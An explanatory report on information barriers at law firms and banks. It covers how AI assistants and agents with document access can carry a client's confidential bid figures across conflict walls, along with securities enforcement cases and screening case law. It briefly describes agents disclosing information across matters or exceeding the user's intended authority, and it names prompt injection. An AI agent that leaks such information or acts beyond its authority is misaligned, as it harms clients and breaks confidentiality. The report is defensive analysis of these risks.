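# Enforcing information barriers inside AI systems with access to privileged documents

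## What are information barriers, and why do AI assistants strain them?

An information barrier is a set of rules and controls that stops confidential information from passing between parts of one organisation. Banks use barriers to separate the staff who advise on takeovers from the staff who trade shares. Law firms use them when two clients' interests conflict, and usually call them "screens" or "ethical walls", though older texts say "Chinese wall". These barriers were designed for people and paper, and govern who sits on which floor and who may open which file. Banks and law firms now also run AI assistants that search their documents and write answers from what they find, and a barrier designed for human readers does not automatically restrict software that reads on their behalf.

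Suppose a firm has three clients: Alpha and Beta, which are rival bidders for the same listed company, and Gamma, which has no interest in the deal. A separate team works for each client. (Assume that professional rules and the clients' consent allow the firm to act for both bidders.) Beta's board has privately agreed to pay up to $42 a share, and a memo with that figure is in the firm's document store. If the figure reaches the Alpha team, Alpha can win the auction with a bid of $42.10.

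### What the barrier protects

The broadest protection for Beta's memo is the lawyer's duty of confidentiality. The Supreme Court of Missouri's *Confidentiality of Information* (1985), the state's version of the American Bar Association's model rule, applies this duty to all information relating to a client's representation, whatever its source. The duty even covers a remark that reveals nothing protected but could reasonably lead a third person to a protected fact.

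Legal privilege is narrower. It limits what a court can compel a lawyer or client to produce as evidence. If Beta wrote the memo to get legal advice, privilege probably covers it, and an opponent in litigation cannot force the firm to hand it over. But privilege does not prevent a colleague at the firm from opening the file.

Because the target is a listed company, the $42 figure is probably also material nonpublic information (MNPI), which is unpublished information that a reasonable investor would consider important. The law restricts trading on it. *Investment Banking Compliance* (Sacks and Blau, 2025) describes the bank's barrier as a way to keep MNPI from employees who buy, sell or recommend the securities it concerns.

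Need to know is a working principle rather than a legal category, under which people get information only if their task requires it, whatever their rank. It is more selective than the barrier. A junior on Beta's own team who is preparing a competition filing is allowed through the barrier but doesn't need to know the price ceiling. The Gamma team has no conflict with Beta, but it has no reason to read the memo either, and anyone on that team who did read it could be tempted to trade on it.

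By default, lawyers in a law firm can share information about the firm's clients with each other. Missouri's rule allows this unless a client has asked the firm to confine the information to particular lawyers. A barrier is therefore an exception that somebody has to set up for each conflict, often on top of a document store that much of the firm can search.

An information barrier requires several measures at once. *Agents and Ethical Walls* (Pereyra, 2026), an essay for the legal AI company Harvey, lists the usual ones at law firms: software that checks for conflicts, access controls on the document system, separate floors, restricted email groups, separate billing codes, and written notices to the people on each side. The American Bar Association's model rules include denying a screened lawyer access to the files in their definition of screening (Spahn, *ABA Model Rules Specific Notes*,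 2022). Banks also monitor trading, since a suspicious trade may be the first sign that information has crossed the barrier.

The main control on the files themselves is the access control list (ACL), which names the people and groups allowed to open a given document. The ACL for Beta's memo should name the Beta team and perhaps a few senior or compliance staff. The discussion below concerns what happens to the memo's contents once they leave the file that the ACL is attached to.

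### How an assistant answers, and how an agent differs

A language model on its own has no access to the firm's files. Most document assistants get round this with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a design in which a system searches a document store and gives the results to a language model to answer from. In outline:

1. Ahead of time, software cuts the documents into passages and indexes them. Many systems convert each passage into a list of numbers, arranged so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers.
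2. An associate types a question. The software converts the question in the same way and finds the passages that lie closest to it.
3. The software checks those passages against the ACLs and drops any that the associate may not open. Systems differ in when they do this and how thoroughly, and some skip it.
4. The software places the remaining passages next to the question, and the model writes an answer from the whole.

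A model's context is all the text it has available when it produces an answer or an action, as in step 4. This includes the question, the retrieved passages, earlier turns of the conversation, and standing instructions. An ACL controls who may open a file, but not which parts of the context a model may use for which sentence of its answer, so once a passage is in the context, it can influence anything the model writes.

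An agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps by calling tools such as search, email or file editing. The model writes a request, for example a search for valuations of the target, and ordinary software runs the search and adds the results to the context. The model uses the results to write its next request, and this repeats until the task is done. The associate who set the task may see none of the intermediate steps.

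AI agents strain information barriers partly because they can reach more material. An isolated prompt-based tool works from what a lawyer gives it, whereas an agent may have standing access to email, messaging, client files and calendars, according to the State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The State Bar warns that a badly configured agent may disclose confidential information across different matters. Agents also read much faster than people, and nobody is going to check every retrieval by hand. Pereyra puts a junior associate's reading at 30 to 50 documents a day, slow enough for a supervisor to notice a file that should not be there, and an agent's at hundreds in minutes. These figures are illustrative, not measured, and Harvey sells a product meant to solve this problem.

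### Five places where Beta's price could cross

**Retrieval.** An Alpha associate asks the assistant what a sensible opening bid would be. The search ranks passages by how closely they match the question, so Beta's memo would rank near the top because it deals with the same target, week and decision. Gamma's files would rank much lower. The search therefore ranks documents highest where the conflict is most serious, and only the permission check keeps Beta's memo out of the results.

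That check can work correctly and still miss a copy, because someone may have saved the memo under the wrong client or pasted the figure into a chat channel. Pereyra adds that many document systems "fail open", meaning that when they cannot determine whether to grant access, they grant it and log the event for later review. He wants agents to skip the document instead, even if their work is less complete. Vendors have begun to connect their tools to the software in which firms record their walls. Harvey released a connector to one such product, Intapp Walls, in July 2026, and its competitor Legora announced closer work with Intapp in August. The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 reported both developments in *法律AI恐洩漏機密 律所築防火牆防利益衝突踩紅線* (2026), relaying a report in The National Law Review. The same report warned firms against relying on the document system's own security once AI search extends to Microsoft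 Teams and SharePoint, which hold many stray copies.

Some people are allowed to see both sides of the barrier. Suppose a senior partner who oversees both teams asks an assistant to compare the two bids, then asks it in the same conversation to draft a note to the Alpha team. Every permission check passes, because the partner may open every file. But the $42 figure is now in the model's context when it writes the note, and keeping it out of the note depends on the model's judgement and the partner's proofreading.

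According to Pereyra, the breach happens when an agent working for the Alpha team opens the memo, even if no lawyer ever sees the result. This strict view fits some rules better than others. Sacks and Blau describe a defence in US securities law that depends partly on whether the person who made the investment decision was aware of the information. If a program reads a passage and discards it, no trader becomes aware of it. But the firm would still have to show that the program discarded the passage, which is harder than showing that nothing opened the file.

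**Memory.** Many agents store notes and reuse them in later sessions, which is much of what makes them useful on a deal that runs for months. An agent working for Beta might save a one-line note about the price ceiling. The memo has an ACL, but the note has one only if somebody built the memory system to copy it across. Without the ACL, the same agent, or another that shares its notes, could use the ceiling in a later task for Alpha. A lawyer in that position should recognise the conflict and decline the work. Pereyra says that an agent has no such instinct and will use whatever context it has to produce the best work product. Designers can try to train or instruct a model to recognise such conflicts, but a firm could not assume that this had worked.

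**Model weights.** Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a chosen set of documents. A firm might do it so that drafts follow its house style. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and the weights have no separate passage or file that the firm could find and restrict. If Beta's memo was in the training set, the weights may contain traces of it, and everyone who uses the model uses the same weights. The State Bar of California describes a version of this risk with outside products, where the provider may train on what one user types and the model may then use it in a response to someone else. Pereyra's essay, which calls for enforcement at the retrieval, context and output layers, does not cover fine-tuning.

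**Output.** When the model writes a document, email or calendar entry, the new item takes its permissions from where it is saved or sent, not from the memo's ACL. It also may not keep the memo's sensitivity label, a tag such as "Confidential" that software may use to restrict handling. The output can leak the memo's contents without stating the figure. A recommendation that Alpha open at $42.10, with no reason given, passes on what matters in Beta's memo without quoting it, and a filter that scans for Beta's name or for "$42.00" would let it through. Missouri's rule on remarks that lead a listener to a protected fact addressed this kind of leak long before language models existed. Agents that can send messages add the risk of prompt injection, in which text placed in material a model reads causes it to follow an outsider's instructions.

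### Friction as an unofficial control

Firms have never relied on official permissions alone to keep documents secure. *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026), published in Fortune on 3 December 2026, describes a comedy sketch in which an employee asks Microsoft's Copilot assistant for help with her first-quarter goals. Copilot finds a restructuring file marked not for sharing and suggests that she plan around losing her job in February. Such a leak is plausible. Microsoft says that Copilot shows users only organisational data they already have permission to view, but that can include a great deal, because companies share sites with all their staff, create public links, and leave group memberships unreviewed for years. This problem, in which permissions let people open more documents than anyone intended, is usually called oversharing. Many organisations don't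 fix it before switching an assistant on. *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools* (Poireault, 2026) reports a study by the software vendor Syskit in which only 43% of organisations with agents in Microsoft 365 had completed a permission review.

For years a badly secured file was still fairly safe, because finding it was tedious. John writes that the search might take an ordinary employee "untold hours", and that this effort alone often protected the information. Michael Bargury, co-founder of the agent-security company Zenity, told him that the designers of permission systems assumed friction would deter curious people, whereas agents "don't get frustrated or tired". An assistant needs no new permissions to find such a file, because it can easily search everything the existing ones allow.

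Office search engines let nosy employees find sensitive files long before AI assistants did, but an employee who typed "restructuring" into the search box had to suspect that the file existed and decide to look for it. Brenda only asked about her goals, and the software searched the files for her. For a barrier, this difference may matter more than the speed. An Alpha associate who would never look for Beta's papers can ask an innocent question about bid strategy and read the answer before noticing where it came from, and the associate can't be made to forget it.

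How often this happens is unclear. Bargury says that Zenity has seen "many cases" of agents revealing material information to employees who should not have had it, but John's report gives no count, and Zenity's business is monitoring agents. The argument also applies to some documents more than others. A correct ACL protects Beta's memo without any help from friction, as long as the assistant respects it. Friction protected the copy in a forgotten shared folder and all the Gamma papers that nobody thought sensitive enough to restrict.

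### Preventing the flow, and proving it

A firm needs a barrier to keep information in, and it also needs to be able to show that the barrier worked. When an opponent asks a court to disqualify a law firm, Pereyra writes, the court wants evidence of who was screened, when, by what measures, and whether the measures worked. Regulators ask banks for similar information. FINRA's *Targeted Examination Letter on Information Barriers*, from the body that oversees US brokerage firms, requests training materials, a description of the firm's surveillance systems, an overview of the exception reports those systems generate, and a spreadsheet of the mergers and acquisitions on which the firm advised.

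When people read files themselves, the log of who opened a file is a decent guide to who knows its contents. A JD Supra summary of a report by US Securities and Exchange Commission staff highlights reviewing such logs as one of several practices. The log is no longer a reliable guide when people use an assistant. It may correctly show that nobody on the Alpha team opened Beta's memo, even though the figure in it reached the team through a saved note or a retrieved copy. FINRA's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* lists this difficulty among the risks of agents, because complicated, multi-step tasks can make an outcome hard to trace or explain.

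If an AI system can reach both clients' files, it therefore needs to keep Beta's figure from the Alpha team, and the firm needs to be able to show afterwards that it did. Suppose Alpha bids $42.10, having worked the number out honestly from public accounts. Beta will want to know how Alpha arrived at a bid ten cents above Beta's limit. To answer, the firm would need records of what the Alpha team's assistant retrieved, what notes it carried over from earlier work and which documents it was trained on. Without those records, the firm could not clear itself, even though nothing had leaked.

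## What do securities laws require of a barrier, and do barriers between people hold?

Records proving that Alpha's bid was honest would answer Beta's complaint, but they might not satisfy a securities regulator. US law requires brokers and fund managers to maintain working controls on MNPI. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces that law, can penalise a firm for weak controls even if nobody has misused information. Law firms mostly answer to courts and professional rules instead, so suppose for now that the firm advising Alpha and Beta is a bank with its own trading desk.

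### From a private promise to a statutory duty

The American rule began with a case against the broker Merrill Lynch. In 1966 Merrill was managing a bond issue for Douglas Aircraft when Douglas warned it that profits would be far lower than investors expected. According to the SEC, Merrill's staff passed the warning to large institutional customers, who sold Douglas shares before the public heard. To settle the case in 1968, Merrill agreed to adopt written procedures to keep such information inside its underwriting division. Other firms set up similar barriers, although no statute required them to.

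Congress made the practice compulsory in the Insider Trading and Securities Fraud Enforcement Act of 1988, which placed almost the same duty on two kinds of firm. Section 15(g) of the Securities Exchange Act (15(f) in older texts) covers broker-dealers, which trade securities for customers or for themselves. Section 204A of the Investment Advisers Act covers firms that manage other people's investments, including many hedge funds. It requires them to "establish, maintain, and enforce" written policies and procedures "reasonably designed", given the nature of their business, to prevent the misuse of MNPI (OpenJurist, *15 USC 80b4a*).

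A firm can therefore break the law by having no policy, by letting a good one lapse, or by ignoring the one it has. But a "reasonably designed" policy need not be infallible, so a bank has not necessarily broken Section 15(g) if a banker deliberately gets round a sound barrier. The SEC has to show that something was wrong with the barrier. In one case JD Supra describes, a broker used a customer's confidential information to buy shares in a company that a private equity firm was about to acquire. The SEC charged the broker with insider trading and separately charged the broker's employer with having inadequate policies.

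Neither statute lists the controls a firm must have, because the policies have to suit the firm's own business. The SEC's staff gave some guidance in 2012 after examining 19 brokerage firms. According to Proskauer's *Information Barriers at Broker-Dealers*, one concern was how much the groups with MNPI interacted with people inside and outside the firm who did not have it. The good practices JD Supra lists from the staff's report include checking who has access rights to computer networks and who holds key cards. They also include reviewing trades in loans, options and credit default swaps, since someone with inside information can trade those instead of the shares.

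Under European law, a barrier can make a bank's trade lawful. Haselmann, Leuz and Schreiber (2023) explain in *Know Your Customer* that the EU's Market Abuse Regulation forbids trading on inside information, but Article 9 lets a bank trade a company's shares while another of its departments holds inside information about that company. The bank must have "adequate and effective" internal arrangements to ensure that its traders don't have the information. The UK kept its own version of the regulation after leaving the EU. US law offers similar protection through the defence mentioned earlier, for trades by someone unaware of the information, but Sections 15(g) and 204A apply whether or not the firm needs that defence.

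### Liability without proof of misuse

The Virtu case shows that the SEC can bring a case over a weak information barrier without alleging much misuse. Virtu Americas, a broker-dealer, executed orders for large institutions and also traded for itself. The SEC (2023) alleged that from January 2018 to April 2019 practically anyone at the firm or its affiliates, including its own traders, could open a database of customers' completed trades using two generic usernames and passwords that staff widely shared. The database identified the customers and what they had traded. A large investor often spreads a purchase over several days, so a trader who saw Monday's trades could guess at Tuesday's and buy first.

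The SEC's announcement did not identify any trader who had done this. The SEC alleged that the open database created a significant risk of misuse, and that Virtu had told some customers that only employees who needed the data could see it. Virtu Financial (2023), the parent company, responded that the period in question came before it integrated the post-trade data of Investment Technology Group, another broker.

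Virtu asked the court to dismiss most of the claims, and in August 2024 the judge refused. At the hearing, lawyers for both sides agreed that no earlier case was directly about Section 15(g), though the duty was by then 36 years old, according to National Law Review's *SEC Settles with Broker-Dealer for Policy and Procedure Violations* (2025). The case ended without a trial on 2 December 2025. According to the SEC's *Virtu Financial, Inc.; Virtu Americas LLC* (2025), Virtu Americas agreed to pay $2.5 million and accepted a permanent order not to violate Section 15(g), without admitting or denying the allegations. The SEC dropped its other claims, including those about misleading customers. The settlement confirms that the SEC will bring such a case, but it barely clarifies what "reasonably designed" means.

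Investment advisers had faced similar cases in 2024. Sound Point Capital Management managed collateralised loan obligations (CLOs), which are funds that pool many companies' loans and sell investors slices of the pool. It also traded slices of its own and other managers' CLOs. Its credit business took part in lender groups, where it learned confidential facts about companies whose loans were in those pools. A policy that bars trading in a company's own securities can easily miss a trade in a fund that holds the company's loans. Dean and Burton note in *Why a Rare SEC Dismissal May Not Reflect a New Approach* that the Sound Point case was one of several significant Section 204A cases in which the SEC alleged no insider trading. The commissioners approved the case by four votes to one, and Sound Point paid $1.8 million.

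Marathon Asset Management settled with the SEC on 30 September 2024 and paid $1.5 million. Marathon invested in the debt of struggling companies and joined ad hoc creditors' committees, in which lenders negotiate as a group with a borrower. The law firm Seward & Kissel, which does not name Marathon, describes the charge as a failure to have reasonably designed policies for material nonpublic information obtained through that committee work.

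In December 2024 the SEC alleged a substantial risk of misuse at the hedge fund Silver Point Capital, as it had at Virtu, but this time the case failed. A lawyer consulting for Silver Point had sat on a committee of creditors during the restructuring of Puerto Rico's defaulted bonds. The SEC alleged that between September 2019 and February 2020 the lawyer received MNPI from a confidential mediation and had extensive contact with Silver Point's trading desk, without involving the compliance department. The desk was buying Puerto Rico bonds during that time, more than $260 million of them according to The San Juan Daily Star.

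Silver Point refused to settle. It said a four-year investigation and a review of roughly 350,000 documents had found no evidence that the lawyer passed on inside information (Bond Case Briefs, *SEC Moves to Dismiss Case Against Hedge Fund Silver Point Capital*, 2025). In March 2025 the SEC filed to dismiss its case, subject to the commissioners' approval (Hedgeweek, *SEC moves to dismiss Silver Point lawsuit*). By 7 April it had dropped the suit (Steele, *SEC Drops Suit Against Silver Point Over Atty Info Access*, 2025).

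The dismissal does not establish that liability without misuse is over, because the case had weaknesses of its own. Seward & Kissel point out that the SEC would have had to argue that Silver Point's barrier was badly designed because the firm's internal oversight did not extend to its outside lawyer. That lawyer, who had held much of the relevant evidence, had also died. Dean and Burton warned firms not to read too much into the dismissal, and the Virtu settlement nine months later suggests they were right. Still, the SEC is probably less willing to bring such cases now. According to the National Law Review article, its current leadership has often avoided pursuing technical violations in favour of traditional fraud.

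### What the cases imply for an assistant with wide access

Suppose the bank connects an assistant to its documents through a single account that can read everything, and relies on written instructions to the model to keep deal papers away from traders. That account is much like Virtu's shared logins. Anyone who can use the assistant might be able to get the papers through it, and the document store's log may record only the account's name. The SEC could argue that this barrier was not reasonably designed even if it found no trader who had obtained a deal paper.

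The argument is much weaker if the assistant searches with each employee's own permissions. The assistant then gives the trader no new access, although it will more quickly find files that were shared too widely. Designs between these two leave a lot of room for dispute, because nobody has litigated how reliable a software check must be to count as reasonable. A system that occasionally lets a document through might pass, as long as the bank had tested it, watched for failures and fixed them.

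One lesson of the settlement, according to Alston & Bird's *SEC Settles with Virtu over Customer MNPI Controls* (2025), is that a firm's disclosures must match its actual data access and system permissions. If the bank promises Beta that only the deal team can see its files, it needs to know whether an assistant's account can read them too.

In the Marathon and Silver Point cases, the SEC objected that the adviser's policies did not address a particular way the adviser could receive MNPI. A bank whose policy covers phone calls, meetings and file permissions, but not an agent's saved notes, would be open to the same complaint once it started using agents. The statute requires the policy to take account of the nature of the business, and using agents changes how the bank handles information. This is an inference from two cases that never reached a verdict, and a court might not accept it.

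### What trading data show about human barriers

Enforcement cases are a poor guide to how often barriers fail, since they include only the failures that regulators noticed and decided to pursue. Economists have instead looked for leaks in trading records. If a bank's traders do unusually well in the shares of companies that the bank lends to, information may have crossed the barrier. But banks may lend to companies in industries they understand, and traders can profit legitimately from that understanding. Most of the work in these studies goes into distinguishing the two explanations.

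*Information flows within financial conglomerates* (Massa and Rehman, 2008) studied mutual funds that belonged to the same financial group as a bank. After the bank made a loan, its sister funds bought far more of the borrower's shares than unaffiliated funds did. Those holdings outperformed the funds' other holdings in the same industry, and comparable shares elsewhere, by up to 1.6% a month. The pattern was largely confined to funds near the lending bank, and appeared mostly in young, small and poorly performing fund families. Massa and Rehman conclude that the information passed through informal channels such as personal acquaintances. That is plausible, but a fund near the bank may also be near the borrower and know it better without receiving information from the bank.

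The timing of a leak is easier to pin down when researchers know exactly when investors received the information. Ivashina and Sun (2011), in *Institutional stock trading on loan market information*, used loan renegotiations, in which a borrower explains its finances privately to its lenders. Many of those lenders are investment institutions that also trade shares. An earlier draft, Ivashina and Sun (2007), in *Institutional Stock Trading on Loan Market Information*, sets out the design:

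1. They picked renegotiations that changed the interest rate, because such a change typically needs every lender's consent. Every lender would therefore have heard what the borrower had to say.
2. They used company filings to identify the lenders, and checked that the public did not get the information until several days later.
3. They compared the lenders' trades in the borrower's shares with other managers' trades in the same shares, which deals with the possibility that the shares simply did well.
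4. They also compared those trades with the same lenders' trades in other companies, which deals with the possibility that the lenders were simply good investors.

In the published version, the lenders' trades in the borrower's shares outperformed by about 5.4%, annualised. The 2007 draft put the figure at 8.8%, so the estimate is sensitive to the method or the sample. The draft describes the lenders' barriers as paper procedures, weaker than the physical and functional separation inside banks. These procedures may have done little to stop a lender from trading on what it heard, so the result can't be applied to a bank with separate floors and restricted systems.

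Griffin, Shu and Topaloglu (2012), in *Examining the Dark Side of Financial Markets*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They used US data from 1997 to 2002 that recorded trading at the level of individual brokers. Much of the earlier evidence came from institutions' quarterly reports of their share holdings, which show roughly what an investor bought but not on which day. The three researchers examined from several angles whether investment banks' clients profited from the banks' work on takeovers, share issues and loans, and found little sign of it. They took this to mean that institutions are reluctant to use inside information "in traceable manners", which leaves open the possibility that institutions use it in ways that are harder to trace.

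### The German banks

Haselmann and colleagues had better data than any of these studies. Germany's financial supervisor, BaFin, kept a record of every trade by every bank with a German licence, and the central bank kept a register of large loans. The two authorities had never linked these records for supervision. The researchers used the combined data for 2012 to 2017, which covered 47 banks and 618 listed companies. They treated a bank as having a lending relationship with a company if it was the company's largest lender or provided at least a quarter of its loans. They examined how each bank traded on its own account around 39,994 corporate events, such as earnings reports, profit warnings and takeovers. The analysis covered about 168 million trades.

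Unscheduled earnings news that moved a share by more than 2% against the market is the most useful for testing whether barriers hold, because it is hard to predict. A bank that traded at random would buy before good news and sell afterwards, or do the reverse around bad news, about 25% of the time. Banks with no lending relationship did so 25.8% of the time. A lending relationship raised the figure by 6.2 percentage points, to around 32%.

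Banks earned roughly €400,000 more per quarter on each borrower's shares than on the shares of companies with which they had no lending relationship. Banks made nothing on average from trading those other companies' shares. The average relationship bank had 11 borrowers in a given quarter, so it earned about €4.4 million extra per quarter.

Could the traders just have known these companies well? Haselmann and colleagues offer three reasons to doubt it:

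- The advantage existed only while the lending relationship did. Banks showed no significant edge in the same company's shares before the relationship began or after it ended, whereas real expertise would take time to build and time to fade.
- Within the same pair of bank and borrower, the effect was about three times larger in the quarter after a new loan. German law requires banks to obtain financial information before they lend.
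- Some events involved a borrower and an unrelated company, for example when the borrower took the other company over. The borrower's bank was about 20 percentage points more likely to trade the unrelated company's shares in the right direction before and after the joint event. It showed no such skill around that company's other news.

The last of these is the hardest to explain away, because a bank that had studied the unrelated company carefully should have done well around its other announcements too.

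The researchers could not see how the information crossed the barrier. Loan officers may have talked to traders, but the researchers also suggest a route that needs no conversation, through the bank's risk managers, whom banking rules require to see both sides. Suppose the trading desk has bet that a borrower's shares will fall, and the lending side learns that the borrower is about to receive a takeover offer. The risk managers can see that the bank is about to lose money. They can't tell the traders why, but they may cut the size of the position the desk is allowed to hold, and an experienced trader can guess the reason. Consistent with this account, banks tended to close their bets against borrowers before good news and to sell their holdings before bad news. However, the study had no data on the position limits, and conversations between loan officers and traders would produce the same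 trades.

Some of the evidence points to deliberate concealment. Banks built their well-timed positions in borrowers' shares out of many small trades. Traders commonly split orders to avoid moving the price, but the banks did this more often with a company's shares after they became its lender. Their advantage also disappeared around news that moved a share by more than 10%. Almost all the insider-trading prosecutions that BaFin disclosed for those years involved moves of that size, so banks may have avoided the events most likely to attract attention. Other traders seem to have been suspicious, because they gave a relationship bank worse prices on the borrower's shares when they dealt with it directly and knew who it was. The prices were worse by between a fifth and a quarter of the usual gap between buying and selling prices.

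This partly reconciles the German results with those of Griffin and colleagues. If institutions avoid using inside information where someone could trace it, researchers who look there will find little evidence of it. The two studies also covered different conduct, since Griffin and colleagues concentrated on banks' clients and market-making, while Haselmann and colleagues studied banks' trading on their own account.

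The German study is strong evidence that information got through the walls, but much weaker evidence about how well they worked, because it could not compare banks with good walls to banks with bad ones or none. A wall that stopped nine leaks in ten could still leave a pattern like this in the data. The results also come mainly from a few institutions, with five banks accounting for 83% of the lending relationships.

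Still, the existing arrangements with which an AI system would be compared may themselves leak. The risk managers are an especially useful precedent because they resemble an assistant that can read both clients' files. A trading limit and a recommendation that Alpha open at $42.10 contain no confidential text, but each conveys confidential information because someone with access to both sides made a decision that affects one of them. Banks accept that danger for a small group of risk managers because financial stability depends on their seeing everything. It is harder to justify for a drafting assistant, which could usually do its job with one client's files.

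### What US regulators have said about AI

Regulators have so far dealt with AI mostly through existing rules. Under the SEC's examination priorities for fiscal year 2026, published in November 2025, examiners will check whether firms have adequate policies to supervise their use of AI, including in trading. The passage on AI does not single out MNPI. In June 2025 the SEC withdrew a proposed rule on brokers' and advisers' use of predictive technology, but that rule concerned software that steers customers towards choices that profit the firm, and would not have governed information barriers.

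FINRA has come closer to addressing the subject. It says its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology, so a firm that must supervise an employee's handling of information must also supervise a tool that does the same work. FINRA's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* warns that agents' actions may be hard to trace, and that agents may exceed the authority the user intended or unintentionally store or disclose sensitive information. These warnings cover MNPI but don't set a specific standard for it. FINRA suggests that firms consider monitoring what agents can access, recording their actions and deciding which steps a person must approve.

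No published SEC or FINRA information-barrier case appears to have centered on an AI system. Until one does, a bank has to infer what "reasonably designed" means for an AI agent from cases about shared passwords and creditors' committees.

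## What must a law firm show to prove that a screen works?

A law firm usually has to prove that its screen works, whereas the SEC has to show what was wrong with the design when it challenges a bank's barrier. When a current or former client asks a judge to remove the firm from a case, the firm must persuade the judge that its screen protects what that client told it. Most of the evidence comes from the firm itself, since nobody outside can see who talked to whom.

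### How one lawyer's conflict spreads

Suppose Nora advised Beta on its bid while at another firm, then joins the firm that advises Alpha. She can't work for Alpha on the deal, because she still owes Beta a duty of confidentiality. Her new colleagues can't either, because a doctrine called imputation treats one lawyer's conflict as the conflict of everyone in the firm. Lawyers in a firm talk to each other and share its profits, and Beta has no way to check what Nora tells her colleagues. Hiring her could therefore disqualify the firm from the deal, unless the local rules allow a screen and the firm can show that the screen works.

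The American Bar Association's Model Rule 1.6 requires lawyers to keep client information confidential and to make reasonable efforts to prevent accidental disclosure and unauthorised access. Rule 1.10 sets out when one lawyer's conflict of interest is imputed to the rest of the firm, and the exceptions. Rule 1.0(k) defines screening as isolating a lawyer from any participation in a matter, through timely procedures that are "reasonably adequate under the circumstances" to protect information the lawyer must protect.

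Epstein Becker Green's *Rule 1.10 Imputation of Conflicts of Interest General Rule* (2023) lists the conditions of the exception that could help Nora's new firm. The firm must screen her in time and give her no share of the fee. It must promptly send Beta a written notice that describes the screen, states that the firm and Nora are complying with the rules, mentions that a tribunal may be able to review the arrangement, and promises to answer objections. The firm and Nora must also certify their compliance, a requirement the ABA added in 2009, according to Downey Law Group's *Ethics Screens* (2011). Beta can make written requests for certificates at reasonable intervals, and is due another when the screen ends.

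States often change this part of the rules. The ABA's version lets a firm screen Nora even if she ran Beta's bid, but California's allows screening only if she did not substantially participate in the same or a related matter, according to the Bar Association of San Francisco's *Ethical walls are not a panacea for imputation of conflicts*. If a newcomer had substantial responsibility for Beta's matter, Ohio's rule bars the whole firm from opposing Beta in it, according to OBLIC's *Prof Cond R 1.10 Imputation of Conflicts of Interest General Rule* (2025). North Carolina's rule, reproduced by Justia, requires timely screening and prompt written notice.

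The New Hampshire Judicial Branch's *Rule 1.10. Imputation of Conflicts of Interest* sets an unusual test, under which a firm cannot screen a lawyer who had substantial involvement in a matter or who "received substantial material information" about it. The second condition could matter more once lawyers use AI assistants. A lawyer who never worked on Beta's matter may still know the price because the assistant at her old firm once showed her the price memo.

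The exception in Rule 1.10(a)(2) covers only conflicts that a lawyer brings from an earlier firm. A firm that advises Alpha and Beta at the same time cannot cure the conflict with a screen alone. It also needs informed consent from both clients, where the rules allow them to give it. Beta would probably insist on a screen as a condition of consenting, and the firm would then have to prove that it had kept its promise to Beta and met its professional duties.

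### Two American cases about timing

Whether a screen works can depend on when it starts. In *LaSalle National Bank v. County of Lake* (1983), a lawyer who had worked for the county joined a private firm in February 1981. The firm represented a bank that was suing the county, but it did not screen him until August, after the county had moved to disqualify the firm. He swore that he had told his colleagues nothing relevant. The federal appeals court in Chicago still upheld the disqualification of the whole firm, because for six months nothing had been in place to prevent even an accidental disclosure. The court also noted that the relevant facts were almost entirely under the firm's control.

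In *Cromley v. Board of Education* (1994), a teacher was suing her school board when her lawyer left to become a partner in the firm defending the board. To screen him from the case, the firm kept the files in another office where he had no access to them, told its staff not to discuss the case with him, and gave him no share of the fees. The court found these measures timely and effective and let the firm continue defending the board.

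Neither court had evidence that anyone had leaked anything. The firm in *LaSalle* lost because it had no procedures to support its sworn denial. A firm that gave its assistant access to every client's files in February and set up the walls in August would similarly lack procedures for the months in between, when the assistant could have run thousands of searches.

### KPMG and the prince

English law has a stricter test, which comes from *Prince Jefri Bolkiah v. K.P.M.G (A Firm)* (1998). In that case, the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held accountants who do litigation work to the same standard as solicitors.

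Prince Jefri, the Sultan of Brunei's youngest brother, had chaired the Brunei Investment Agency, which manages the government's external assets. KPMG had audited the agency since 1983. Between 1996 and 1998 KPMG also helped the prince with a large lawsuit, under the code name Project Lucy. It assigned 168 people to his affairs, for about £4.6 million, and they learned what he owned, where it was and which companies held it. The work ended by mid-May 1998. In July the agency hired KPMG to trace large sums transferred out of its funds, an investigation called Project Gemma that could lead to civil or criminal proceedings against the prince. KPMG did not tell the prince or ask for his consent.

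KPMG took a lot of trouble over the barrier:

- It admitted people to Gemma only after they confirmed that they held none of the prince's confidential information. Eleven of the roughly 50 people on the project had worked for him before, but KPMG maintained that none of them knew anything confidential.
- Most of the work took place in Brunei. The London team had a restricted room in a different building from the forensic accounting department, and its own file servers.
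- KPMG's solicitors held the Lucy papers, and KPMG deleted the electronic files from its servers.
- The solicitors interviewed everyone on Gemma, and all of them swore that they had no confidential information from the prince. Another 146 people who had worked for him confirmed that they had not discussed confidential matters outside the team. The solicitors could not trace 23 others, who had left the firm.

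KPMG lost anyway. The prince first had to show that KPMG held confidential information of his that was relevant to a job against his interests. The burden then moved to KPMG to show that there was no risk of the information reaching the Gemma team. Lord Millett, who gave the main judgment, said the risk had to be real rather than fanciful or theoretical, but not necessarily substantial. CMS Law-Now's *House of Lords rule on the inadequacy of Chinese Walls* (1999) quotes the judgment, which called KPMG's task a "heavy burden" that extended to information someone might disclose "unwittingly or inadvertently".

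Part of the problem was that KPMG had built the barrier for this one matter, inside a single department. Lord Millett wrote that a wall must be "an established part of the organisational structure of the firm", in a passage quoted by Accountancy Age's *Big Five* (1999). He didn't want courts to depend on statements that staff had sworn for the purpose. He contrasted KPMG's arrangements with those in the financial industry, where good practice called for permanent barriers. The German trading data suggest that he may have overestimated how well the banks' barriers work.

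Lord Hope thought a court should be strict even when nobody has shown a leak, because after a leak it may be very difficult to prove "how and when the information got out", who received it and what harm it did. The client might never get adequate compensation, while the firm can always turn down the new job. He therefore thought that everything was likely to depend on the measures in place before any leak.

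Under securities law, a bank's "reasonably designed" barrier can fail occasionally and still be lawful. Under *Bolkiah*, even a sensible, expensive and honest barrier is inadequate if it leaves a real risk of disclosure. The ABA's definition of screening falls between the two because its wording, "reasonably adequate", resembles the securities standard, but in practice the law firm has to produce evidence that the screen works.

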